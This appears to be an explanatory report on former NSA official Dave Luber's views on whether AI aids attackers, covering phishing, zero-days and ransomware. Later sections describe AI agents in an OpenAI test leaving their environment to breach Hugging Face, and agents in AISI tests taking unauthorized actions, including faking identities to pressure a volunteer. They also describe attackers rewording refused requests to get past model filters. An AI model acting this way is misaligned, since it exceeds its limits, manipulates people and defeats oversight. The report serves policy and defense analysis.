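# Dave Luber on how AI changes cyber offense and defense

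## Dave Luber's career and public record on AI

David Luber is a former official of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer networks. He was its director of cybersecurity from 1 April 2024 to 30 May 2025, at the end of about 38 years there, some of them in the unit that breaks into foreign networks. Since retiring he has worked as a consultant and speaker, and in 2026 he spoke about what artificial intelligence (AI) does for hackers at two of the security industry's main conferences. He has said little about AI in public, and his comments are of interest mainly because few people have held senior posts in both attack and defense and are free to talk about it.

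### The Cybersecurity Directorate

The NSA has two missions. It collects foreign communications and electronic signals such as those from radar and weapons systems (signals intelligence), and it protects American systems (cybersecurity). Luber told the Cyber Focus podcast in October 2024 that the agency had "combined these strengths" about five years earlier to form the Cybersecurity Directorate, according to the episode notes in the McCrary Institute's *Signals Intelligence, Zero Trust, and the Next Generation Workforce*.

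The directorate's job is to prevent and eradicate cyber threats to the Department of Defense, the companies that supply it, and "national security systems", according to the NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Dave Luber as Director of Cybersecurity* (2024). In *Cybersecurity is National Security*, an episode of the NSA's *No Such Podcast*, Luber explained that the last term covers selected parts of civilian departments and the systems that support the military and the intelligence agencies. It doesn't cover ordinary businesses, although the directorate also publishes advisories that anyone can use.

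Interception helps the NSA with defense because analysts learn from it which flaws a foreign hacking group exploits, which tools it uses, and how it hides. They then separate "what we know from how we know it", as Luber puts it, so that they can describe the technique to outsiders without revealing the source. Companies and allied agencies compare the description with what they see on their own networks and report their findings to the NSA. Much of the exchange with companies takes place at the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, an unclassified site where government and industry analysts work on the same cases.

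Luber's example was a May 2023 "hunt guide", a set of instructions for finding a particular kind of intruder, to which more than a dozen companies contributed. The intruders were Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who had got into US critical infrastructure and were using the operating system's ordinary commands. This is called living off the land, which means attacking with the tools and accounts already present in a network, so that there is little or no malware to detect. One common response is anomaly detection, which means learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it. According to The Record's *NSA cyber director Luber to retire at month's end*, the case changed American thinking about China's hackers because they appeared to be positioning themselves for a war, whereas the older worry had been that they would steal trade secrets.

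### From the hacking unit to the directorate

Luber joined the NSA straight from high school, through a work-study program, and earned his degrees at night. He went on to hold several offensive posts, including chief of the Remote Operations Center within Tailored Access Operations, the agency's elite hacking unit, and chief of its Advanced Network Operations. He also directed NSA Colorado and worked on intelligence programs in the office of the Secretary of Defense. He then became executive director of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare organization, where he was the highest-ranking civilian and third in command. INSA's *Dave Luber*, a biography from an intelligence trade association, puts the command at over 12,000 personnel, more than 6,000 of them in 133 operational teams.

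Luber moved from Cyber Command to the Cybersecurity Directorate, where he served as deputy director and then succeeded Rob Joyce as director. He held that post for fourteen months. The Record reported that he retired by the normal route and did not take the early exit then on offer. The Trump administration had fired the NSA's chief, Gen. Timothy Haugh, the month before, and the agency was trying to cut 8 percent of its civilian staff.

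Luber connected the two halves of this career on Cyber Focus, where he said that protecting critical systems takes a "hacker mentality". That experience bears fairly directly on AI. An intrusion, meaning unauthorized entry into a network and what the attacker does once inside, involves finding a way in, getting passwords, moving from machine to machine and staying unnoticed. Whether AI gives attackers anything new depends a good deal on which of those tasks used to need rare skill or many hours of labor, and someone who has run a hacking operation knows firsthand which ones did. At the directorate, Luber then saw what hostile groups were doing to American networks.

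Luber's hacking experience does not guarantee good judgment about AI models, though. He held the hacking posts before going to Cyber Command, so they taught him how people break in with conventional tools. Joyce had 35 years at the agency and experience in the same directorate, but he conceded in August 2026 that he had underestimated what the models could do in the technical stages of an attack, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026).

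### The AI Security Center

Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's outgoing director, announced an AI Security Center in September 2023, in a speech covered by Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The center was to consolidate the agency's existing work on AI security. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* describes it as the focal point for good practice, methods of evaluating AI systems and risk frameworks, for use by the military, the intelligence agencies and their suppliers.

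On the NSA podcast Luber gave the center three objectives:

1. Detect and counter foreign threats to the AI systems that the United States wants to use in its national security systems.
2. Build partnerships with industry, and with the military and intelligence bodies that want to adopt AI.
3. Develop and promote good practice in securing AI.

His example of the third was guidance on deploying AI systems securely, which the NSA had published on 15 April 2024 with the FBI, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and partners in the "Five Eyes" alliance of English-speaking countries.

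All three objectives are about securing AI. The center's current web page, the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines that work as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A model can learn the wrong thing if an adversary slips corrupted material into its training data. It can do the wrong thing if somebody manipulates its instructions, and it can reveal secrets it took in during training or use. The page treats this work as an extension of secure software development that also protects the training data, the training software, the model and its abilities.

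Using AI for security is different from protecting AI systems. David Imbordino, who now heads the directorate, gave an example of such use in September 2026. He said in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) that AI could help the agency "triage so much more" of the data it takes in and bring analysts to the important pieces faster than present methods, which can take days or weeks. The two activities overlap, since a model that sorts intelligence also needs protecting, but they raise separate questions. Luber's podcast remarks were about protecting AI, though they are easy to misread as being about using it. When his fellow guest, Maj. Gen. Jerry Carter, brought up AI as a source of battlefield advantage and asked for his thoughts, Luber described the center's work on keeping AI systems safe from foreign interference. He made no claim there about how much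 AI helps hackers or defenders.

The center has since changed its name, and the NSA's page now uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI". AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but the NSA's page uses the term for technology already in use. President Trump had told a technology summit that he disliked the word "artificial" and wanted a new name for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. In October 2026, the State Department ordered that all its official communications use "super intelligence". The NSA gives no reason for its own change. Luber's three aims are still on the page, nearly unchanged, except that the first now concerns vulnerabilities in the systems instead of foreign threats to them.

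Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the NSA was replacing its directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, all due to be fully working by January 2027. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, gave October as the expected start. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, quoted Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, calling the overhaul "probably necessary". Matishak also reported that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI security work, was still unclear in September. Luber's account of how the agency's parts fit together describes the NSA of 2024, so some of it may already be out of date.

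### The statements in date order

Several terms appear in Luber's comments and the related evidence. Generative AI is AI that produces text, code, images or sound on request. Large language models are the kind that produces text and code. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to give up passwords or run harmful software, and spear phishing targets one chosen person. An influence operation is a covert campaign, usually by a state, to sway opinion in another country.

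A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists when somebody first exploits it. A known flaw is already public and endangers those who have not installed the fix. Ransomware gangs, criminals who lock up or steal a victim's data and demand payment, have traditionally relied on known flaws.

The public occasions are these:

- **March 2024, The Cipher Brief** (a national security news site): AI in defense and the NSA's own use of it.
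- **8 May 2024, RSA Conference, San Francisco:** the "State of the Hack" session with Joyce, mostly on threats to infrastructure.
- **5 September 2024, *No Such Podcast*:** the three aims of the AI Security Center, in the NSA's *Cybersecurity is National Security* (2024).
- **2 October 2024, Cyber Focus podcast:** the NSA's two missions and its partnerships, in Cyber Focus' *Signals Intelligence, Zero Trust, and the Next Generation Workforce* (2024).
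- **March 2026, RSA Conference:** AI as help with methods that attackers already used, in phishing, influence operations and intrusions.
- **5 August 2026, Black Hat conference, Las Vegas:** AI as a way for ransomware gangs to get and use zero-days.

Two of the six may contain nothing on AI. HealthITSecurity's *NSA leadership discusses critical infrastructure cyber threats* covers the May 2024 session and reports Luber's remarks on Volt Typhoon, ransomware and attacks in which "cyber can turn to physical", but none on AI. The notes to the Cyber Focus episode list nine main topics, none of which is AI.

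The September podcast was also probably recorded earlier, in the spring of 2024, soon after Luber took over the directorate. In it he said the AI Security Center was founded "six months ago" and called the April guidance one of its first publications. Asked where the agency would be in five or ten years, he named staff training, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and "zero trust", the practice of designing a network on the assumption that intruders will get in. He did not name AI, which had come up earlier in the conversation only because Carter raised it. This evidence suggests that AI was a secondary subject for Luber in public while he held the job, well behind China and the defense of infrastructure.

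Luber's public record on AI then has a gap of seventeen months. He was due to give the "State of the Hack" address again at the RSA Conference in April 2025, but he and other federal officials withdrew within days of Haugh's dismissal. When he next spoke publicly about AI, in March 2026, he was a private citizen and the technology was much stronger. Any difference between his 2024 and 2026 statements could come from changes in the technology, greater freedom to speak, or a different audience, and six occasions are too few to separate these explanations.

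### Limits of the record

Secrecy affects Luber's statements from 2024 the most. The NSA can share its findings under a rule that separates them from their sources, but this also removes the evidence an outsider would need to check them. A director of cybersecurity may be well placed to know what a foreign group is doing, but listeners have only the director's word for it. *No Such Podcast* is also the NSA's own program, where agency staff ask the questions, and nobody on it pressed Luber on anything.

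No full transcript of the Black Hat panel, the source of Luber's later statements, is public, and the main account is a Nextgov article. It directly quotes only one sentence of his on AI, "I think that's changed", and paraphrases the rest, including the part about zero-days and ransomware gangs. Jamison (2026), *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*, is a summary of the Nextgov article rather than a second source, and it omits the contrast Luber drew with the known flaws such gangs used to rely on. The gist of his remarks is reasonably secure, but it would be unwise to rely much on their exact wording.

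Joyce's remarks are also easy to mistake for Luber's, because "former NSA cybersecurity director" has described both men since May 2025. Most of the quotations in the Nextgov article are Joyce's. The Cipher Brief's *Former NSA Director of Cybersecurity on Transformative Power of AI* is an interview with Joyce, on the same site that carried Luber's remarks of March 2024. A reader who searches for Luber's views on AI will find Joyce's first, and Joyce's are more numerous and more vivid.

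Luber now earns money from cyber threats as a subject. He has his own firm, Luber Cyber LLC, and *David Luber*, an August 2025 biography from the speakers' bureau Leading Authorities, advertises his keynote talks and mentions work on advisory boards. The Black Hat panel belonged to World Wide Technology, which sells security products among much else. These ties give him some reason to make threats sound serious. However, the biography does not mention AI, and its selling points are Volt Typhoon and attacks on cloud systems. In March 2026 Luber also presented AI as help with methods that hackers already had, which would be odd if he were simply trying to alarm people.

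## AI as help with known methods: phishing, influence and intrusion

AI can help an attacker in a fairly modest way, by making an existing method cheaper, faster or more convincing. The precautions that work against other phishing emails also work against those written by a language model, such as training staff to check before they click and setting up networks so that one stolen password doesn't open everything. Luber took roughly this view in March 2026. Five months later he made the stronger claim that AI could give ransomware gangs zero-days, which would be a new ability for them.

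The two views are hard to separate in practice. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's top official for cyber policy, told the House Armed Services Committee in April that AI was a "force multiplier" for the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of cyber operations. Speed and scale fit the modest view, but sophistication fits it less well, because a more sophisticated attacker may be doing things they couldn't do before.

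### Where text and code help in an attack

In a typical intrusion, the attacker chooses a target, sends a deceptive message, gets in, moves around inside, and then steals or damages something. Language models help most where the work consists of reading, writing or scripting.

Choosing a target largely involves reading about who works at an organization, what software it runs and whom its staff trust. Microsoft reported in February 2024 that Russian and North Korean hackers were using language models to research vulnerabilities, write scripts and do social engineering (the manipulation of people), according to IT Brew (2024). *How large language models are reshaping the cybersecurity landscape* (2024), a set of slides from that year's RSA Conference, lists similar uses by state hackers and adds translation and reconnaissance. Competent hacking groups did these tasks by hand before language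 models.

Text generation helps phishers most directly with writing the email. Good spear-phishing emails used to take time and a fluent writer, so attackers kept them for valuable targets and sent everyone else crude ones. The conference slides warned that a model could use public information about a victim to write a convincing, personalized email in the style of a business contact. By March 2026, Microsoft had described a North Korean group that used AI for persuasive emails and fake personas, according to SiliconANGLE's *Adversaries log in* (2026).

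According to TechTarget's summary, a panel at the 2025 RSA Conference held that generative AI had introduced no new tactics but had led to more convincing scams and a 1,000 percent increase in phishing emails, an elevenfold rise. That figure is a count of emails, so it doesn't measure the harm from phishing, which depends on how many people fall for it.

An attacker who gets no password from phishing can try a known flaw instead. Luber said in spring 2024 that when a new flaw becomes public, Chinese hackers "double down and hack more broadly", according to IT Brew's *Threat actors in China becoming ‘more brazen,’ NSA says* (2024). They need to attack before their victims install the fix, so writing working attack code sooner would help them. Models were of little use for this in 2024. The slides from that year show a model's output with the comment "Clearly not working", and they cite other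 research that also found models unable to write exploits. This stage seems to have changed the most since then. By August 2026, according to Jamison, Joyce was warning that AI was shortening the time between disclosure and exploitation, and that organizations might have to rethink how they patch internet-facing systems.

Once inside, a careful intruder tries to look like an employee. Luber said in September 2024 that Volt Typhoon's methods would force defenders to keep logs for longer so that they could spot "a credentialed user doing nefarious activity", according to The Washington Times (2024). He didn't mention AI, and intruders can use this method without it, but AI can help them find more credentials. Google Cloud reported in March 2026 that attackers were using automated AI scanning to search stolen data for keys and access tokens, which they then used to get into other organizations.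 It also described Hexstrike AI, an openly available system that connects an agent to more than 150 hacking tools and lets it pass work between them without human involvement. Hackers aligned with foreign states were already using it.

Criminal groups often divide the labor, with one group breaking in and another taking over the access. Google Cloud also reported that the time for this hand-off fell from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A drop that steep suggests automation, but an ordinary script can pass on a password in 22 seconds, so the figure is weak evidence about AI in particular.

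Theft benefits from the same ability to sift data quickly, but deliberate physical damage is harder to achieve. Luber feared that Volt Typhoon could use its access to disrupt the cooling of server rooms, or energy and water controls. To do that with a predictable result, an attacker has to understand the particular plant, and better phishing emails don't help with that. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists the difficulty of predicting effects as one reason cyberattacks have rarely achieved the broad, sustained results that people have long expected.

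### Luber's review of his 2024 predictions

At the RSA Conference in March 2026, Luber recalled naming three areas in 2024 that AI could transform, and he assessed how fast AI had moved since. His remarks that day covered phishing, influence operations and intrusions. These may well have been the same three areas, but no freely available account of the talk appears to list the areas he named in 2024 or describe his assessment of AI's pace in any detail.

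It is also unclear where he made the predictions. The most likely place is the "State of the Hack" session of 8 May 2024, the only one the NSA (2024) listed for him in its program for that year's conference. The press report of the session does not mention AI. However, Joyce told Lyons in an April 2025 interview for The Register that he had told the 2024 conference not to worry about AI unleashing a wave of zero-days. If he said this in his session with Luber, AI came up there. The recording of Joyce and Luber (2024), *State of the Hack 2024*, might show whether Luber made the predictions there, and the conference offers it to anyone who registers for a free membership.

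Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, gave a different list of three at the 2023 conference. He said these were the areas of generative AI the agency was focusing on, and one was its use by adversaries, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He also said that AI had not yet fueled more dangerous and sophisticated attacks but could do so within a year.

### Joyce's remarks in 2024

Joyce's 2024 remarks are much better documented than Luber's. On 9 January, while still in office, he told a conference at Fordham University that one of the first things hostile groups were doing with AI was "generating better English language outreach to their victims". He then said that the NSA was starting to see "less capable people" use AI to guide their hacking and improve its technical side, according to Fordham Now.

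The better English is plainly help with an old method. The guidance for weaker hackers is harder to classify, because the techniques are old but the ability is new to people who could not have carried them out alone. The classification depends on whether one considers the method or the attacker. Luber's view in March 2026 was about methods and his claim in August was about attackers, which may be why the two sound further apart than they are.

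In October 2024, by then retired, Joyce told The Cipher Brief that AI could improve spear phishing by generating fake email chains. A chain of earlier messages makes a request look like part of an ongoing conversation, so the victim has less reason to question it. He also said that amazing new zero-day attacks by AI were "not realistic right now", because models could not find such flaws. Six months later he told Lyons that he had become more worried. Joyce and Luber agree about phishing, but the models they were talking about were some seventeen months apart, so it is unwise to use Joyce's 2024 remarks to fill the gaps in what Luber said in 2026.

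### Influence operations

Luber included influence operations in his March 2026 remarks but appears to have said nothing else in public about what AI does for them. When he spoke about Russia in October 2024, he discussed its shift from destructive attacks on Ukraine to espionage, according to The Washington Times (2024).

In September 2024, while Luber was in office, US intelligence officials disclosed that Russia and Iran were aiming AI-generated content at American voters. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the risk depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without detection, develop sophisticated models of their own, or target and spread the content effectively. "Foreign actors are behind in each of these areas," the official said, according to The Washington Times. The following month Nakasone, the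 former NSA director, said he now regarded deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) as one of the election's "nonissues", The Washington Times (2024) reported.

AI makes propaganda easy to write, but somebody still has to get people to read and believe it. OpenAI has since reported banning accounts used by Russian and Iranian influence operators. That fits the "known methods" view, because covert propaganda is far older than AI models. OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, so its reports can't show how much such groups use other companies' models.

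Officials said in September 2024 that deepfakes worked better on a target who was alone, while Microsoft had found that crowds on social media were good at spotting them. Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had apparently just been targeted with a deepfake of a senior Ukrainian official, an attack more like spear phishing than propaganda.

### The Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported

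A case from November 2025 fits the "known methods" view less well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign with ordinary hacking tools. According to Joyce (2026), in *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage*, the hackers divided a complete attack into steps and built a framework in which AI agents performed them from beginning to end. The agents mapped the systems that an outsider could reach, found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, gained higher privileges on the machines and copied data out, and Joyce concluded that the approach worked.

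BestHub's *RSAC 2026* puts the scale of the attack at roughly 30 organizations in finance, technology, chemicals and government, and reports that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. BestHub is a weak, second-hand source. It dates Anthropic's disclosure to September and calls the attack "AI-only", which contradicts its own percentage. Thirty is also the number of organizations targeted, which is a poor guide to how many the hackers got into.

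If AI does 80 to 90 percent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. Thirty targets would then take about as much human effort as three to six used to. This estimate is generous because it assumes that "work" means hours people would otherwise have spent, and it ignores the time needed to build the framework and check what the agents did.

Every step Joyce described was familiar, so AI was helping with known methods. But Sulmeyer argues that attackers have also struggled to assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. If that is right, a tenfold reduction in expert labor could make possible some campaigns that nobody could have staffed before. Joyce likewise attributed the advantage to scale and patience, since a machine can keep reading code until it finds a flaw.

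In the same month, Google's threat researchers said that attackers had moved beyond "productivity gains" and were using malware that calls on a language model while it runs, both to write scripts on demand and to hide its own code, according to Strom in *with Sam Whitmore on offensive agentic AI tactics*. But malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection is decades old, so even this is a borderline case of a new method.

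Others have made much broader claims, which deserve less weight. Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026) reports that a group of venture capitalists and defense executives, speaking at the same March 2026 conference as Luber, said hostile hackers had "fully automated" their attacks within the past six months. People who invest in or sell cyber defenses have an obvious interest in saying so, and Anthropic's case, one of the most heavily automated on record, still needed people. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers an October 2026 report that connected AI with 84 percent of ransomware attacks. That link could be anything from a polished email to an agent that runs the whole intrusion, so the figure doesn't show whether AI helped with known methods or provided a new capability.

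Several people have since defended positions close to the one Luber took in March. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told an audience in September 2026 that AI had exposed long-standing problems in cybersecurity and had not created new ones, according to CyberScoop. Experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that familiar security controls can largely contain the threat from AI agents. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) argues that AI is good at detection and poor at deception. If so, AI should help attackers least once they are inside and have to pass for legitimate users, the stage that worried Luber most about Volt Typhoon.

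These arguments are persuasive about any single attack but less so about many at once, because a control that works still produces alerts that somebody must read and fixes that somebody must install. On 1 December 2026, when security teams were already overwhelmed, the FBI announced a program called Countershift in response to a surge in AI-enabled attacks, according to *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks* (Jones, 2026). "Help" is therefore a fair description of what AI does for a state like China, which already has plenty of skilled hackers and can now use them on more targets, but it less accurately describes what the same automation would do for a small gang that never had such people.

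## Whether AI has given attackers new capabilities

A "new capability" can mean a technique nobody had before, a familiar technique used at a speed or scale nobody could manage before, or something a few rich states could already do that is now available to groups that lacked the money or people for it. Each needs different evidence. A new technique would puzzle the investigators who found it, greater speed or scale would show in the timing of attacks and the number of victims, and wider access would show in who the attackers are.

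In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, AI mainly increased the scale of the attacks. At the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026, Luber described wider access to attack tools, saying he thought ransomware gangs could get and use more zero-days, which had mostly been used by states.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The panel took place a few weeks after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach in mid-July, saying it was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Days later OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could find and exploit software flaws, according to Chertoff Group's *Inside the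 OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach*. OpenAI had loosened some safeguards for the test. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they left the test environment and got into the platform's internal data and credentials.

On the panel, Joyce called this a "watershed moment" and compared it to the Morris Worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet in 1988. He said he had been wrong to expect language models to help hackers mostly with phishing emails and fake media, according to Nextgov.

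Joyce said AI tools weren't necessarily creating new techniques but were getting much better at finding security problems that organizations had neglected for years. Most of the former officials and security experts interviewed for Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* took a similar view. The agents had found exposed systems, stolen credentials and moved between connected machines, as human intruders do, but faster and on a larger scale. It is unclear how much faster they were. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Bloomberg's sources said the attack took hours and would have taken a human weeks, while Reuters' sources described a spree lasting days.

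The day before the panel, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent) of a hacking challenge. The runs used seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

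The 8 percent figure is a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are closer to one long episode than to separate incidents.

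Both incidents are mainly evidence of how hard it is to control capable agents. They bear less directly on Luber's claim, by showing what the strongest models can do with reduced safeguards. A ransomware gang would first have to obtain such a model.

### Luber's argument

Luber's reasoning, as Nextgov reported it, comes down to three premises:

1. Five years ago, well-resourced states were the main users of zero-days, while ransomware gangs generally relied on known flaws.
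2. AI makes it easier to find flaws and turn them into working attacks.
3. AI this capable is becoming widely available.

Ransomware gangs could therefore acquire more zero-days and use them more freely. Luber's reported remarks include the first and third premises and imply the second, which Joyce stated outright on the same panel.

The words "more freely" make sense because each use of a zero-day risks exposing the flaw, which the software's maker can then fix. A state that has spent heavily on one therefore has reason to save it for an important target. A gang that could replace its zero-days cheaply would have less reason to hold back.

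It is less clear whether Luber thought this had already happened. "I think that's changed" refers to a change that has already occurred, but Nextgov paraphrased his next remarks as saying only that gangs "could" acquire more exploits. It is much easier to defend the claim that they could than the claim that they already have.

### Zero-days and ransomware before capable AI

The first premise is generally right, but it has some large exceptions. In July 2021, the REvil gang used a zero-day in Kaseya's remote-management software to spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses. In May 2023, the Clop gang used a zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organizations. Clop demanded money not to publish the data, and didn't lock the victims' files. Neither gang had an AI model that could have found these flaws.

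Luber qualified his claim with "mainly" and "generally" (in Nextgov's paraphrase), so two famous cases don't refute it, but they make it harder to attribute later changes to AI. A successful gang could already use the proceeds of earlier crimes to buy or find a zero-day, so a rise in such attacks after 2021 could just mean that gangs had more money. Better evidence of an AI effect would be small gangs having zero-days, or records of AI agents finding zero-days.

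Cost seems to have been a large part of the barrier. Daniel McCormack, a senior official in the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in June 2026 that "these exploits are expensive, weaponizing them even more so", according to *On Point*, an edited interview published by the military communications association AFCEA. McCormack was explaining how the United States hurts its adversaries by making their tools useless, but his point supports Luber's argument. If gangs have gone without zero-days because of the price, a technology that lowers the price should make them more widespread.

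### AI that finds and exploits flaws

The first reported case of criminals building a zero-day attack with AI came in May 2026, three months before the panel. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent criminal groups were planning a mass attack using a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, a second check after the password. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped them find the flaw and write the attack, though it did not think they had used its Gemini model.

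Part of the evidence was the style of the script, which was full of tutorial-like comments and included a severity score that the model had made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for a script. Google also pointed to the type of flaw. The tool's developer had added an exception that contradicted the security check. Conventional scanners, which look for crashes and mishandled input, tend to miss such mistakes, but a language model can read the code, work out what the developer intended and notice the contradiction. It is therefore plausible that a model found the flaw, but this is still an inference from the kind of flaw.

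The attack was less alarming than the headline and worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google alerted the tool's maker and thought this "may have prevented" the attack, and the criminals' own errors probably hindered it too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). A month later Kate Charlet, who leads Google's security policy, told a Washington panel that an actor had "found and exploited" a zero-day using AI, according to Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026). Her claim is stronger than Google's published account, which describes a plan and names no victim.

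Amazon reported a better-documented case in November 2026. Its investigators found an attacker's control panel on the internet without a password. The panel held the agents' instructions and a history of their runs, so the investigators did not have to guess at AI's role from coding style. The agents had found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program that research teams use to label medical scans. They were able to write files to a server after about 11 minutes, and in a later session they took full control of a university machine, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The human operator chose the goal and targets but left the methods to the agents.

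This is strong evidence for the second premise, at least for poorly defended targets. MONAI Label requires no login unless its owner turns that feature on, and its latest release was in 2024. Success against it doesn't show that the same agents could find a flaw in a well-defended commercial product. As far as anyone knows, the attacker was not a ransomware gang. Amazon linked the operation to China with moderate confidence and did not establish that a government was behind it. But the agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework that a gang could also use.

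For better-defended software, most of the evidence comes from defenders. Ari Schwartz, who runs an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, told the same Washington panel about a company with early access to Anthropic's Mythos. Two years earlier, the company had dealt with 50 exploits for new flaws across all its software, and now Mythos was finding 40 a day. Schwartz called this a 300-fold change, which is about right if the 50 were a yearly total. The company is anonymous and the numbers are second-hand, so they show a very large increase but are not a reliable measure of its size.

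Schwartz also said that Mythos supplies exploit code with each flaw it reports, and that writing such code used to take weeks or months. This matters more for ransomware than his other point, because a gang with such a model would not need specialists to find flaws or write exploits for them.

### Access to capable models

The companies that make Mythos and the models in the Hugging Face break-in try to stop criminals from using them by filtering dangerous requests and banning suspicious accounts. AISI could switch the filters off because it is a trusted testing partner, but a gang can't get that permission just by asking.

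Gangs do find ways around the filters. Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers who posed as security experts to get answers from models, and services that sell anonymous access to premium accounts. In October 2026 the security firm SOCRadar reported on a Russian-speaking operator working with affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The operator used commercial models and, when one refused a request, reworded it to look like part of an authorized security test, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). The operator did this rather than switch models, which suggests it worked often enough to be worth the trouble.

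Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy that no company monitors. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Axios that removing the safeguards from such a model is "trivial". Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs said that open-weight models were "a few months behind" the leading ones and that nobody could add protections to copies already downloaded. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, expected ransomware crews to have the abilities seen at Hugging Face soon. All three work in a business that benefits from concern about attacks, and these were forecasts, not test results. A short lag is still a reasonable forecast, because the best open-weight models have stayed close to the leading ones.

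Even a lag of a few months may help defenders. By the time a gang can run a model of a given strength, software makers have had months to search their own code with a better one, so the gang's model would tend to find flaws that somebody has already found. But this protects users only if the fixes reach them. MONAI Label's maintainers corrected their source code on 19 October, but a month later they had still not published a corrected version for people to install. A gang with a second-rate model would probably find zero-days most easily in neglected software like this, although a program with few users also offers few victims to extort.

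The third premise therefore looks likely to hold, after a delay. The AI that gangs can get will be somewhat worse than the best, and its value to them will depend on how much easily found software remains unpatched.

### Whether gangs need zero-days

Even if all three premises are true, gangs might not bother, because known flaws already work well for them. Microsoft fixed a flaw in its SharePoint software in May 2026, and on 1 July CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. On 11 August, according to the SANS Institute, CISA noted that attackers had used the flaw in ransomware campaigns. A gang that can still find unpatched victims weeks or months after a fix has little reason to pay for something rarer.

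The ransomware cases reported since July 2026 mostly fit this objection:

- **JADEPUFFER, July:** researchers described it as the first ransomware attack run entirely by a language model. It lost the data it had encrypted, according to Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'*, which is bad for business, since victims pay to get their data back.
- **Aurora, August:** the operators used an AI agent against 10 targets, but only once they had credentials or another way in, according to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026).
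- **INC and The Gentlemen, October:** the operator approved each step that the agents took, and the campaign targeted an estimated 62 organizations. SOCRadar called the reuse of passwords the "main force multiplier". At one victim a single password opened the servers, the backups and the security software.

The flaws listed in the operator's records in the October case all have public catalogue numbers. This suggests the flaws were already known, but doesn't prove it, because an attacker can exploit a flaw before anyone catalogues it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a more automated version of the same approach, in which an AI framework attacked already patched flaws without human input. In July, Teruel predicted that hackers would spend the next few months using agents to cut the cost of what they already did, and that has been about right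 so far.

One reply to the objection is that a zero-day, unlike a known flaw, also works on victims who patch promptly, and on all of them at once. That is how Clop reached so many organizations through a single program. The criminals in Google's case were also planning a mass attack. If organizations respond to AI by installing fixes much faster, as Joyce urged on the panel, known flaws will earn criminals less money and zero-days will become more attractive.

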